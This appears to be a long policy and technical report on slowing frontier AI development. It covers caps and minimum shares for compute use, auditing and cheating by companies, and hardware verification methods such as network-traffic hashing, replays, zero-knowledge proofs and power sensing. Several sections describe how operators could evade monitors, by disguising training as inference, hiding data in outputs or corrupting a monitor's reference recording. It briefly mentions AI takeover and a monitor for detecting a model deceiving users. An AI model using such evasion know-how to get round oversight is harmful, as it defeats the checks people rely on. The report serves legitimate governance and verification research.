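A sample of 30 can catch substantial mislabeling. If 10% of the compute in those projects really went to capabilities research, the chance that the sample would include at least one mislabeled project is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If only 1% did, the chance would be about 26% for one report, but almost 100% over a year of fortnightly reports with fresh samples. A reader would still have to recognize the project as capabilities research from the company's own description.

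For the last step, the audit, AI Futures Project's August proposals describe auditors with as much access as a company's most trusted employees, as well as interviews with potential whistleblowers. Dean and Larsen would first place the reports in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. They want to move the reports as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a dedicated law, where false statements would carry serious penalties. They expect the move to make chief executives and boards check their company's figures more carefully.

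### The example of a cut from 64% to 19%

Dean and Larsen illustrate the proposal with figures for how a hypothetical company divides its compute before and after the shift.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer service that also supplies training data | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
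| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Serving customers counts toward capabilities when it supplies training data, so the full capabilities allocation falls from 66% to 20%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers. Compute for misuse classifiers grows by nearly the same factor as compute for customers, as expected if the company checks the same fraction of a larger number of requests.

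The company keeps about 30% of its former research compute. Assuming its total compute stays the same, the formula Tadepalli uses implies that progress would fall to about 30% of its former rate if agents did all the research, or to about 58% if people did.

Capping research at a share of total compute, such as 19%, also lets a company double its research compute by doubling its total. The company could buy old chips cheaply and use them to serve customers, which would let it move newer chips to research if the conversion rate overvalued the old ones. The essay *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary* instead recommends a hard cap on the amount of research compute. This removes the incentive to inflate total compute, but the regulator would have to set a separate cap for each company or apply the same one to companies of very different sizes.

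### Whether other limits need the same records

Lifland argues that nearly every limit on research inputs requires records like these, even if the limit isn't on compute. Otherwise, a company could break almost any rule, including a deployment lag or a required safeguard, on chips that nobody monitors.

This is a strong argument for listing all the company's chips. But many limits could work without a record of why the company runs each job, which is the hardest information to check.

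| Limit | List of all chips | Record of what runs on them | Purpose of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of chips | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Pause in which all compute serves customers | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Maximum size of a training run | Needed for large clusters | Needed for large clusters | Not needed |
| Lag on all internal use of new models | Needed | Needed | Needed only for exceptions |
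| Lag on the use of new models for research | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Cap on capabilities research | Needed | Needed | Needed |

The pause in the table is AI Futures Project's simplest option. A company could use its compute only to serve customers and would have to leave the rest idle. Auditors would check that the company was not training models and that requests came from outside it, without having to judge whether a project was safety research. AI Futures Project regards this as a stopgap. Companies might generate large amounts of training data before the pause and use it afterwards, and their staff could keep finding more efficient ways to run models.

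To monitor large training runs, regulators might need records only from sites with enough connected chips to do them. Lifland replies that full records would still be highly desirable, because regulators need them to limit the software overhang. Someone who mainly wants to prevent very large models could accept a simpler system and a larger overhang.

### What counts as capabilities research

Westover and Sheffield don't try to measure how much each project contributes to capabilities, because one project can serve several purposes and they think the boundaries are too fuzzy. Their definition exempts service to outside customers, "narrow safety activities," and "narrow product development." If auditors can't agree on where the two narrow exemptions end, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping one or both.

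They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. For example, a company with 100 units of compute might be allowed to use 15 for capabilities research. If auditors wrongly count 3 units of safety work toward that cap, the company loses a fifth of its allowance and has a strong reason to appeal. If auditors wrongly exempt a whole kind of research, the company can move far more than 3 units into it and has no reason to report the mistake.

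Dean and Larsen similarly think the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't use exempt compute in a way that greatly improves capabilities. But a strict definition makes useful safety work harder to justify. Under a tight cap, a safety project that also improves the model competes for compute with projects meant only to improve it, and the company may drop the safety project. Casper and colleagues want accounting rules to avoid this kind of disincentive.

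Westover and Sheffield also treat work that uses little compute as negligible. This saves auditors much effort, but it may be risky, because half the discoveries on Barnett's list came from small experiments. A company could fit many such experiments into jobs too small for anyone to examine. A safer rule would exempt small jobs only until their combined compute reached a set limit.

Interpretability research, the study of how a model's internal calculations lead to its answers, shows how the definition might work in practice. Suppose a team examines a finished model, finds a pattern that appears when the model is deceiving a user, and builds a monitor to detect it. The work uses few chips and the results go to the safety team, so an auditor could reasonably exempt it. Now suppose the team uses the same method to learn why the model loses track of long mathematical proofs. If the training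 team uses that finding to fix the problem, the work has improved capabilities and should count. The transcripts and code for the two projects might look almost identical, so the auditor would need to know who received the results. The auditor should also look more closely at any models the team trains for its experiments, because training can take far more compute than examining a finished model.

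Product tuning raises the same question. A company might spend 5,000 chip-hours teaching a model to complete an airline's refund forms. That skill has almost no use in AI research, so the work fits the exemption for narrow products. The company might then spend 500,000 chip-hours training its coding assistant to find bugs in large programs. Customers will pay for this, but the company's own research agents need the same skill, so an auditor should count all 500,000 hours. Teaching a model to follow long instructions is an intermediate case. It would help the airline but also almost any agent, so an auditor who prefers to overcount would include it. A tight cap would therefore hold back many of the general improvements that customers want, as well as research.

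### Minimum shares for customers and published safety work

Instead of capping research, AI Futures Project suggested in August that companies give at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research with published results. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research.

A minimum share of compute for serving customers is easier to check than a cap on the share for research. An auditor checking a 15% cap has to establish that the other 85% isn't capabilities research. With a 70% minimum, the company has to show that the compute served customers, and it can use outside accounts and payments as evidence. The main loophole is that an outside firm could use the model to produce training data and return it to the company. AI Futures Project's best guess is that companies should agree not to buy AI-generated data, and not to train on customer data or anything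 else they retain from serving customers.

For safety research, a requirement to publish replaces classification. A company that used its safety compute to improve capabilities would pay the full cost but share the results with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. However, if companies must publish all their code, safety researchers may avoid testing the production systems that matter most, because their employer doesn't want to reveal how those systems work.

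AI Futures Project would start by requiring companies to spend at least about 5% of their compute on safety research, a share small enough to do little harm if they spent it all on capabilities instead. Companies would publish all the results and most of the code, with exceptions approved in advance for details such as a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions, but the auditors would make sure that any progress in capabilities became public. The minimum could rise to 25% once the arrangement was producing useful safety work. AI Futures Project also considers a version without publication to be a competitive option. Auditors would then confirm that the work was safety research and estimate how much a company would gain by using the findings to improve its main models.

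The suggested minimums would be hard to apply to Dean and Larsen's example company. Idle machines and misuse classifiers already take 11% of its compute, but the minimums leave only 5% for everything else. The rule would have to exclude idle compute from the total and count the classifiers as customer service or safety. Even then, the company would need enough customers to use 70% of its chips, whereas a research cap would let it leave some idle.

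The two approaches also differ in how they count research that advances capabilities as a side effect. AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent directly on capabilities research, bringing the effective total to 10%. Under Dean and Larsen's broad definition, work with such side effects would count against the cap.

### Who should give up compute for safety research

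If a regulator wants more safety research, the compute has to come from customers or from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two options in an economic model of a single company. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from when AI fully automates coding to when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and the company gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

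If the extra compute comes from serving customers, AI reaches each level of ability on the original schedule, but customers lose some service in the meantime. If it comes from capabilities research, progress slows. Safety researchers have more time to prepare for each level, but the company also spends longer at dangerous levels. Customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes available when capabilities research ends.

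Gan compares taking compute from customers with taking it from research by how much risk each removes per unit of customer service lost. The result depends mainly on customers' share of compute after the takeoff period. If all the compute that research frees can serve customers, their share rises from 45% to 95%, so delaying that increase loses them a lot of service. Taking compute from customers then removes about 35% more risk per unit of lost service. If none of the freed compute can serve customers, a delay loses them much less service, and taking compute from research removes about 32% more risk per unit. The two options are equal when customers' share after the takeoff period is 63.5%.

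It isn't obvious which case is more realistic. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool," which suggests customers could use it. But in the same filing, Anthropic warns that its infrastructure might not suit its needs well if they change.

In the main calculation, the regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of their service during the takeoff period. If the division of compute stays constant, this raises the safety share from 5% to 14.8% and lowers the customer share to 35.2%. Using more of the safety compute early works better, because knowledge gained early reduces all later risk. With that timing, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Gan also tested rules that could take compute from research, and the best of them lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

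These percentages depend on assumptions that nobody has tested:

- The 75% comes from an example in AI Futures Project's August proposals. If the chance is 25% to begin with, it falls to 14%.
- Gan sets the value of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, a figure adapted from the same example.
- Half of the normal rate of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Nearly tripling the safety share therefore speeds up learning by only about 36%.
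- The danger ends with the takeoff period.
- A regulator can observe every use of compute and enforce the division, so the model leaves out the problem of classification.

Whether compute for safety should come from research or from customers also depends on how much research already uses. When research has a large share, moving a little of it to safety causes less delay. In Gan's model, taking compute from research causes less delay than taking it from customers once research starts with more than about 64% of the total, even if customers could use everything research frees. Gan notes that Anthropic's accounts for 2026 show at least 73% of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes safety work and other uses besides capabilities research, so the share for capabilities research is lower and could be close to the threshold. A disclosure of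 the kind Dean and Larsen propose would show whether that share is above the threshold.

### Errors and attempts to cheat

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is strong enough to verify a slowdown. A cap would give companies good reason to look for weaknesses, and the proposal describes seven kinds of attack on the records. Two of the most worrying are using compute outside the company and misclassifying capabilities research, because both can happen without anyone telling an outright lie. Dean and Larsen would require each report to state explicitly that the company is doing neither. They also warn that executives could deceive the auditor, or that a group inside the company could evade the system without leadership knowing.

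By one estimate, stronger auditing could keep the error in reported compute use at about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. This estimate comes from analyzing possible attacks and defenses, not from real audits. How much the error matters also depends on what the 6% measures. If it means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%, which is 40% more than a 15% cap would allow. If it means 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be no more than about 16%.

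### The estimated delay from a 15% cap

Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They call the estimate rough, and say they published the proposal quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

Gan's formula for the speed of research offers a way to check whether a year is plausible. It gives the date on which a company with a reduced research share would finish the takeoff period:

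2^(t/12) = 1 + (2^(18/12) − 1)/m

Here t is the length of the takeoff period in months under the cap, 18 is its length at full speed, and m is the initial research speed under the cap as a fraction of full speed. Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of research compute, so research speed doubles every twelve months. If a cap reduces the research share of compute from 64% to 15%, m is the square root of 15/64, or about 0.48. The takeoff period then lasts about 27 months instead of 18, a delay of nine months. If research speed were fully proportional to research compute, the delay would be nearly twelve months.

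The estimate of a year is reasonable on these assumptions, but it depends heavily on how quickly companies add chips. A company with 15% of its compute in research needs about 4.3 times as much total compute to regain the research compute it had at 64%. When compute doubles every six months, that takes 12.6 months, which is the longest delay possible in Gan's model. If compute doubled once a year, the nine-month delay would grow to about twelve months, and the maximum would be 25 months. A company that started with less than 64% of its compute in research would face a smaller cut and a shorter delay.

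A year's delay would still be longer than some other proposals would achieve. Gould and Bostock (2026) used AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to examine Amodei's suggestion that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own research (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has committed to delayed it by 37 days.

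The timing of the delay matters as well as its length. AI Futures Project points out that a cap set at a constant percentage adds most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak, although time is more valuable later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan's formula shows the same pattern. Under the 15% cap, research starts at 48% of its uncapped speed at the same level of ability. This rises to 82% by the end of the takeoff period, because the company reaches each level later, when it has more chips. Dean and Larsen think a one-year delay would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to put a more durable agreement in place.

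## How outsiders could check what chips are doing

A lasting agreement between rival countries would have to work even if neither side trusted the other's records or auditors. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes between checking a system you control and checking one that someone else runs. In the second case, the verifier has to rely largely on signals from an operator who may want to cheat.

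A verifier needs to check for undeclared chips, mainly through sales records and satellite images. It also needs evidence from the data center itself to check whether the declared chips are doing what the operator claims. Two studies from 2025 describe many of the options. *Verification for International AI Governance* introduced "digital perimeters," which create a fixed record of the traffic of a cluster (a group of connected chips). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) examined how sensors outside a chip could reveal what kind of work it is doing.

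### Recording network traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device called a network tap on every data cable connecting a cluster to the outside world. The tap computes a hash of everything that passes, and the verifier keeps the hashes while the operator keeps the data. Months later, the verifier can pick a hash and demand the matching data. The operator can't substitute a more innocent-looking file because its hash would be different.

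The hashes reveal almost nothing about the content, so this method puts trade secrets at little risk. But on its own it proves only that the operator's records match what crossed the cables. It doesn't show what the chips did to produce that data, and it fails if the operator can send data out by an untapped route.

Traffic between chips also helps show what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart considered using network equipment to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. A low limit would severely slow a large training run but have much less effect on serving a model to customers, because a small group of chips can hold a whole copy of the model. It would also do little to restrict small experiments and research agents.

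### Repeating a sample of the work

To find out whether the recorded data came from permitted work, a verifier can have some of the work done again. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that works roughly as follows:

1. Taps record a hash of each request and answer as it passes.
2. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator brings the matching data, along with the declared model and code, into a secure room with no outside connection.
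3. Machines in the room repeat the computation and compare the results with the originals.
4. Only a report in a format that both sides agreed in advance leaves the room.

The sample can be small. If one answer in a thousand came from something other than the declared model, a random sample of 3,000 answers would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, whether the cluster produced a million answers or a billion.

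Comparing the results is difficult because two chips can run the same calculation and get slightly different numbers. *TOPLOC* describes a hash that tolerates these small differences, computed from a model's intermediate calculations. In the paper's tests, the hash detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms, and worked across different types of chip.

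A successful replay shows that the declared answers are genuine, but the chips could still have done other work when not producing them. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, describes a way to limit how much information from such hidden work could be sent out. All traffic passes through a device that the verifier controls. The better a replay of the permitted work can predict each token of output, the less room the operator has to hide other information in it.

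Suppose a cluster outputs 10 million tokens a second, and the operator can hide one bit in each. The operator could then send out a secretly trained model with a trillion one-byte parameters in a little over nine days. If the operator can hide only a hundredth of a bit per token, this would take about two and a half years. Even at that lower rate, sending a 10-kilobyte description of a better training method would take less than a second. The approach could therefore prevent the operator from sending out a large hidden model, but it would not prevent them from sending out a research discovery.

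Replays also put the most valuable secrets at risk, because the room where they run must contain the real model, code and customer prompts. The operator could repeat the work in a room that the verifier controls, or the verifier could repeat it in a room that the operator controls. Either way, the hardware and guards must satisfy both an operator who worries that the room will leak secrets and a verifier who worries that the operator has rigged it.

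### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof would make the room unnecessary. It is a mathematical proof that a calculation is correct, which anyone can check without learning the secret numbers used. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats such proofs as a fallback until the technology matures. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described the best proofs for language models as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

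Proving that a particular model produced a particular answer now takes far less computation than it used to. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve, a prototype that does this, in November. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it uses about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. One H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second, and checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

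Proving every answer would be too expensive for a large service, at 72 times the normal cost. Proving one answer in a thousand, chosen at random after the fact, would add only about 7% to the computing bill. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules. But FlashProve covers inference, not training, and like a replay, it can't show what else a chip was doing. Anthropic also doesn't promise that the published protocol, the computer-checked mathematics and the running code all match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

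### Sensing power from outside the chip

Power sensors can show what a chip is doing at every moment, including work missing from the records. Training, unlike inference, updates the model's parameters. These updates draw power in a distinctive pattern because the chip spends most of each update moving data rather than calculating.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI, then trained a classifier to distinguish training, inference and other work. It was 97% accurate on models that were not in its training data.

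The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. For each disguise, they tested a classifier that had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48% to 88% under the hardest one. An extra test for the parameter update raised that last figure to at least 98%. Scher and Thiergart had warned that operators could fool many simple classifiers by making training about 20% slower, so these results suggest that a good external sensor would force operators to slow training more to hide it.

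Chips already report their own power use, which would be a much cheaper source of data. But the operator's software reads those figures, so the operator could forge them or replay old ones. An external probe avoids this problem, but somebody has to install it on the hardware and probably keep watch on site.

A power sensor doesn't need access to prompts, code or parameters. It could still leak secrets, since researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct a model's design and parts of its text. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked almost as well with only one in 256 of the measurements, so a coarser sensor might reveal less and still be accurate enough.

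### A monitor that learns only permitted work

A classifier can fail on work that its designers didn't anticipate. Scher and Thiergart suggest instead recording the power pattern of permitted work while an inspector reviews the code, and later raising an alarm whenever the pattern departs from that baseline. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports what appears to be the first experimental test of this idea with an external sensor.

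Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current drawn by one H200 chip running a model with 168 million parameters. The permitted activities were generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle, and the prohibited activity was training, either openly or under one of five disguises. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of permitted activities, cut into five-second windows. This statistical model scores how unusual each window is, and Kimpson used a separate set of permitted recordings to set the score at which a window counts as suspicious. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows are suspicious.

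| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Five-second windows of prohibited training flagged | At least 99.9%, including all five disguises |
| Episodes of training that alternated with permitted inference | All 188 detected |
| Typical delay before the alarm | 3 seconds (median) |
| False alarms during permitted work | One in 8.8 hours |

The episodes lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. Kimpson counts 47 of them as detected because an alarm was already on when they began. The chip was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours, which makes the false alarm rate less impressive. There were no false alarms during the half hour it spent generating text, but a test that short can't rule out a true rate of six an hour.

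The monitor also depends completely on the recordings of permitted work, which Kimpson calls the reference. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. This makes the monitor useless, but the verifier would notice. A more dangerous mistake was using idle time to set the alarm threshold but not to fit the model. The threshold then rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and never raised a false alarm.

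A dishonest operator could also keep the monitor from raising an alarm by running training while the verifier makes the reference recording. The monitor then treats training as normal, and in some of Kimpson's tests a small amount of training was enough to cause this. Verifiers would therefore need to control the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training. Even that test can mislead them, because a corrupted monitor may still flag obvious training but miss disguised training.

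An alarm also doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule. The monitor's alarm was on almost constantly when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which lead to an investigation rather than an accusation.

### From one chip to a data center

If each of 100,000 chips raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the verifier would receive about 11,000 an hour. It could ignore alarms unless many chips raised them at once, and it would still detect a large training run. But it would miss small experiments, which account for much of the research that a limit is supposed to slow.

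A real data center also runs a far wider range of work than Kimpson's test, which used one small model on one chip. A company may serve dozens of models, some spread over many chips, with demand changing by the hour. The reference has to include every kind of declared work, and nobody has measured how much recording this would take or whether permitted and prohibited work would still differ enough to tell apart. The differences were already small in Kimpson's test, where the best-disguised training scored only slightly above the alarm threshold. A reference made in one session also flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

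The operator in the experiment didn't adapt to the monitor, and the five disguises didn't include the one that worked best in Gargiulo and Kulp's study. Both studies used an H200 hosted by the same company, Amodo Design, so they provide little evidence of how well the results carry over to other hardware. When Kimpson tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp published, one labeled all prompt reading as training, and the other missed one of the disguised training runs entirely.

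Measuring a whole building's power use would take far fewer sensors. Using simulated power data, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that a building's meter could detect training hidden among declared inference. The method relies on the chips in a large run working in step, so that their power use rises and falls together. It would be much less useful for detecting small experiments, which have little effect on the building's total.

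### Secure features inside the chip

Hardware attestation could also let outsiders check which software a chip has loaded. The chip computes a hash of the software and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer installed. A verifier can then confirm that a genuine chip loaded the approved program. The check needs to reveal only the hash, provided the verifier has another way to establish what the program does.

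Some chips already offer attestation. But according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's security guarantees for the H100 don't cover sophisticated physical attacks. That may be acceptable for a bank that rents chips in someone else's data center, but it is a serious gap when the suspected cheat is a government that physically holds the chips and has good laboratories. A rival state would also have to trust the manufacturer, and China is unlikely to trust Nvidia, as is the United States to trust Huawei.

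Cankaya and colleagues list further proposals, including tamper-proof enclosures for existing processors and small added chips that monitor memory traffic. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a method that tries to avoid relying on trusted hardware. A verifier gives the chip computational tasks and uses timing and memory measurements to estimate how busy it is. This could help expose hidden work on a supposedly idle chip, but it is less suited to identifying what the work is.

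### Permitted and prohibited inference

All of these methods distinguish training from inference better than they distinguish one kind of inference from another. A power monitor would register both a customer's coding request and a research agent's work on an experiment as inference, because the chips do the same kind of calculation for each. FlashProve could show that the declared model produced both outputs, but not what they were for.

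Replays can reveal more because the prompts and answers enter the secure room. A classifier approved by both sides could read them there and report only the share that appeared to be AI research. It would have the same difficulty judging purpose as a company's own auditor, and it would have to read customers' private requests.

Network taps could help by showing where a cluster sends its answers. If the cluster's cables lead only to outside customers, research agents on it can't directly start experiments on the company's other machines. A front company could still pose as a customer, so the taps would work best alongside checks on accounts and payments.

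The physical methods are more useful for rules that don't depend on what a computation is for. Proofs and replays can show whether a company uses only models old enough to satisfy a deployment lag. They can also support inference-only verification, which confirms that monitored chips run only inference from permitted models (Lui 2026, *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*). A strict version would slow research because many experiments involve training small models. Those experiments would have to stop on the monitored chips, although the agents could keep running.

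The same approach could enforce a cap on research. If a company may use 20% of its compute for research, a verifier could check that the other 80% runs only inference and leave the research chips largely unmonitored. The company would keep most of its research secrets, and nobody would have to classify each experiment. Research agents would be the main loophole, because the company could run them on the monitored 80% unless the verifier confirmed that the answers went to real customers.

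Lui warns against relying entirely on inference-only checks. Verifying training, for example by confirming that a run stayed below a certain number of operations, is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue. An agreement that lasted for years would probably need to include this kind of verification.

### What inspectors could do now

The field is small and young. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over 100 researchers and engineers attended a May meeting on trustworthy evidence about AI systems, including evidence from recomputation, sensors and proofs. These methods are at quite different stages of development.

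| Method | What it can show | Risk to trade secrets | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing network traffic | The operator's records match what crossed the cables | Low | Familiar components, but the full system is still a design |
| Repeating a sample | The declared work produced the recorded results | High unless the secure room works | Inference checks work in tests; secure rooms are still designs |
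| Zero-knowledge proofs | A particular model produced an answer | Low | Working prototype, affordable only for samples |
| Power sensing | The chip's activity looks like permitted work | Low to moderate | Laboratory tests on single chips |
| Attestation by the chip | A genuine chip loaded approved software | Low | On sale, but weak against an owner with a good laboratory |

Until better tools arrive, people would have to do most of the checking. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests placing inspectors alongside a company's staff, where they could question employees, examine the hardware by hand, and direct AI agents to search the company's data for possible violations. AI Frontiers argues that this would make it extremely difficult to carry out an unapproved training run unnoticed.

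This is more plausible for large runs than for small experiments, which can look much like a company's other work. Inspectors with this much access would also learn more about a company's secrets than any sensor could. A company might accept that from its own government but is unlikely to accept it from a rival's. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore discusses how to develop verification tools that both countries can trust. Each country would be suspicious of a sensor designed only by the other.

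David (in Somerville) expects that without such tools, an international pause on training would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. It is much easier to confirm that a building uses almost no power than what 100,000 busy chips are doing. But a shutdown would cut off customers, so the main benefit of better verification would be to let the data centers run again for permitted work.

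## Why a fixed limit loosens, and whether to measure ability instead

A fixed compute limit will weaken over time, even if inspectors can verify it perfectly, because improving algorithms and training data let companies build more capable models each year with the same number of operations. A regulator can keep lowering the limit to compensate, or limit the ability of AI systems directly.

### How quickly a fixed cap loosens

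Analysts measure algorithmic efficiency by the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If reaching that level took 9 × 10^24 operations last year and takes 3 × 10^24 now, efficiency has tripled. Most estimates count gains from better data as well as better algorithms.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes a draft international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 operations. The draft also notes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a fixed cap would allow more capable models every year. After one year, a run at the cap could produce a model that would have taken 3 × 10^24 operations when the rule began. After two years, the figure would be 9 × 10^24, close to the EU's threshold of 10^25.

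A freeze on compute would still remove much of the growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and algorithmic efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, while the compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year.

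Nobody knows precisely how fast efficiency grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of 3 to 4 times. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest central estimate of these.

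The estimates differ so much partly because companies rarely publish their training compute, which often leaves analysts to draw a trend through a handful of models. Ho points out that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute, which would imply an absurd yearly improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times. Existing estimates also miss many of the gains from reinforcement learning and other later training.

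### How much of the gain depends on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10.

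Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. When they extended the trend to the compute levels of 2023, 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and data.

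If this is right, much of the apparent steady flow of new algorithms was a few old ones producing larger gains as companies bought more chips. Forethought calculates that with compute held at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, compared with every 7 or 8 in the usual estimates. At that rate, the compute allowed under a fixed cap would become 3.6 times as effective after two years, instead of 9 times, and there would be less need to restrict research as well as compute.

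The same finding counts against plans that let training runs grow while holding back algorithms. AI 2040, a scenario by AI Futures Project, would let runs grow a millionfold by 2035. Forethought argues that algorithms that depend on scale become more obvious as runs get larger, because even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM today.

But the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the conclusions extend to 10^23. Ho also points out that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. If gains from data don't depend on scale, they will loosen a fixed cap no matter how small the permitted runs are.

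### When permitted progress speeds up research

These estimates come from years in which people did most of the research. Once agents do it, the progress allowed under a cap can make the next round of progress come sooner. After METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sharply raised an earlier estimate of how much research labor more capable models add. Davidson's view of how far that labor can speed up research changed little, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow research later.

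Suppose that efficiency triples in the first year and that each tripling makes research 50% faster. The second tripling takes eight months and the third a little over five. After two years, a fixed cap allows the equivalent of about 20 times the original inputs, rather than the 9 times it would allow if each tripling took a year. If the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the agents improve, the triplings take longer and the cap loosens more slowly.

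A cap on total research compute restrains this feedback loop better than a cap on the size of training runs, though more efficient software still lets a company run more agents on the same chips.

### Lowering the cap

The simplest correction is to lower the cap on a published schedule. A regulator would cut it by about 9% a month to offset a threefold gain each year. Companies could plan for the cuts, and nobody would have to test a model. But the schedule works as intended only if the assumed growth rate is right.

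| Actual growth in efficiency per year | Fixed cap after two years | Cap cut threefold each year, after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (13-month doubling) | 3.6 times | 0.4 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | No change |
| 10 times | 100 times | 11 times |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 400 times |

The last row is probably too pessimistic for a company at the frontier. MIRI's figure describes how quickly later models match a level that others have already reached. Distillation can help those later models, but a company aiming for a new level has no better model to distill from.

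A regulator could instead choose a rate of progress and work out the cap from it. An older proposal would let the largest training run grow by a fixed fraction of an order of magnitude each year. If the fraction is 0.2, the permitted run grows by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6, each year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute would grow almost fivefold. To hold that growth to 1.6-fold, the regulator would have to cut the permitted run by nearly half each year.

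Commenters on that proposal suggested correcting the compute limit with a basket of benchmarks, as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation. The regulator would then respond to measured progress and wouldn't need to forecast efficiency. But companies could move into fields that the basket leaves out.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most developed basket of this kind. It combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, so that analysts can compare models years apart even though the early benchmarks have become too easy. For each model and benchmark, Epoch AI assumes that:

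expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of scores, using models tested on several benchmarks to link those benchmarks. It then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get a rating.

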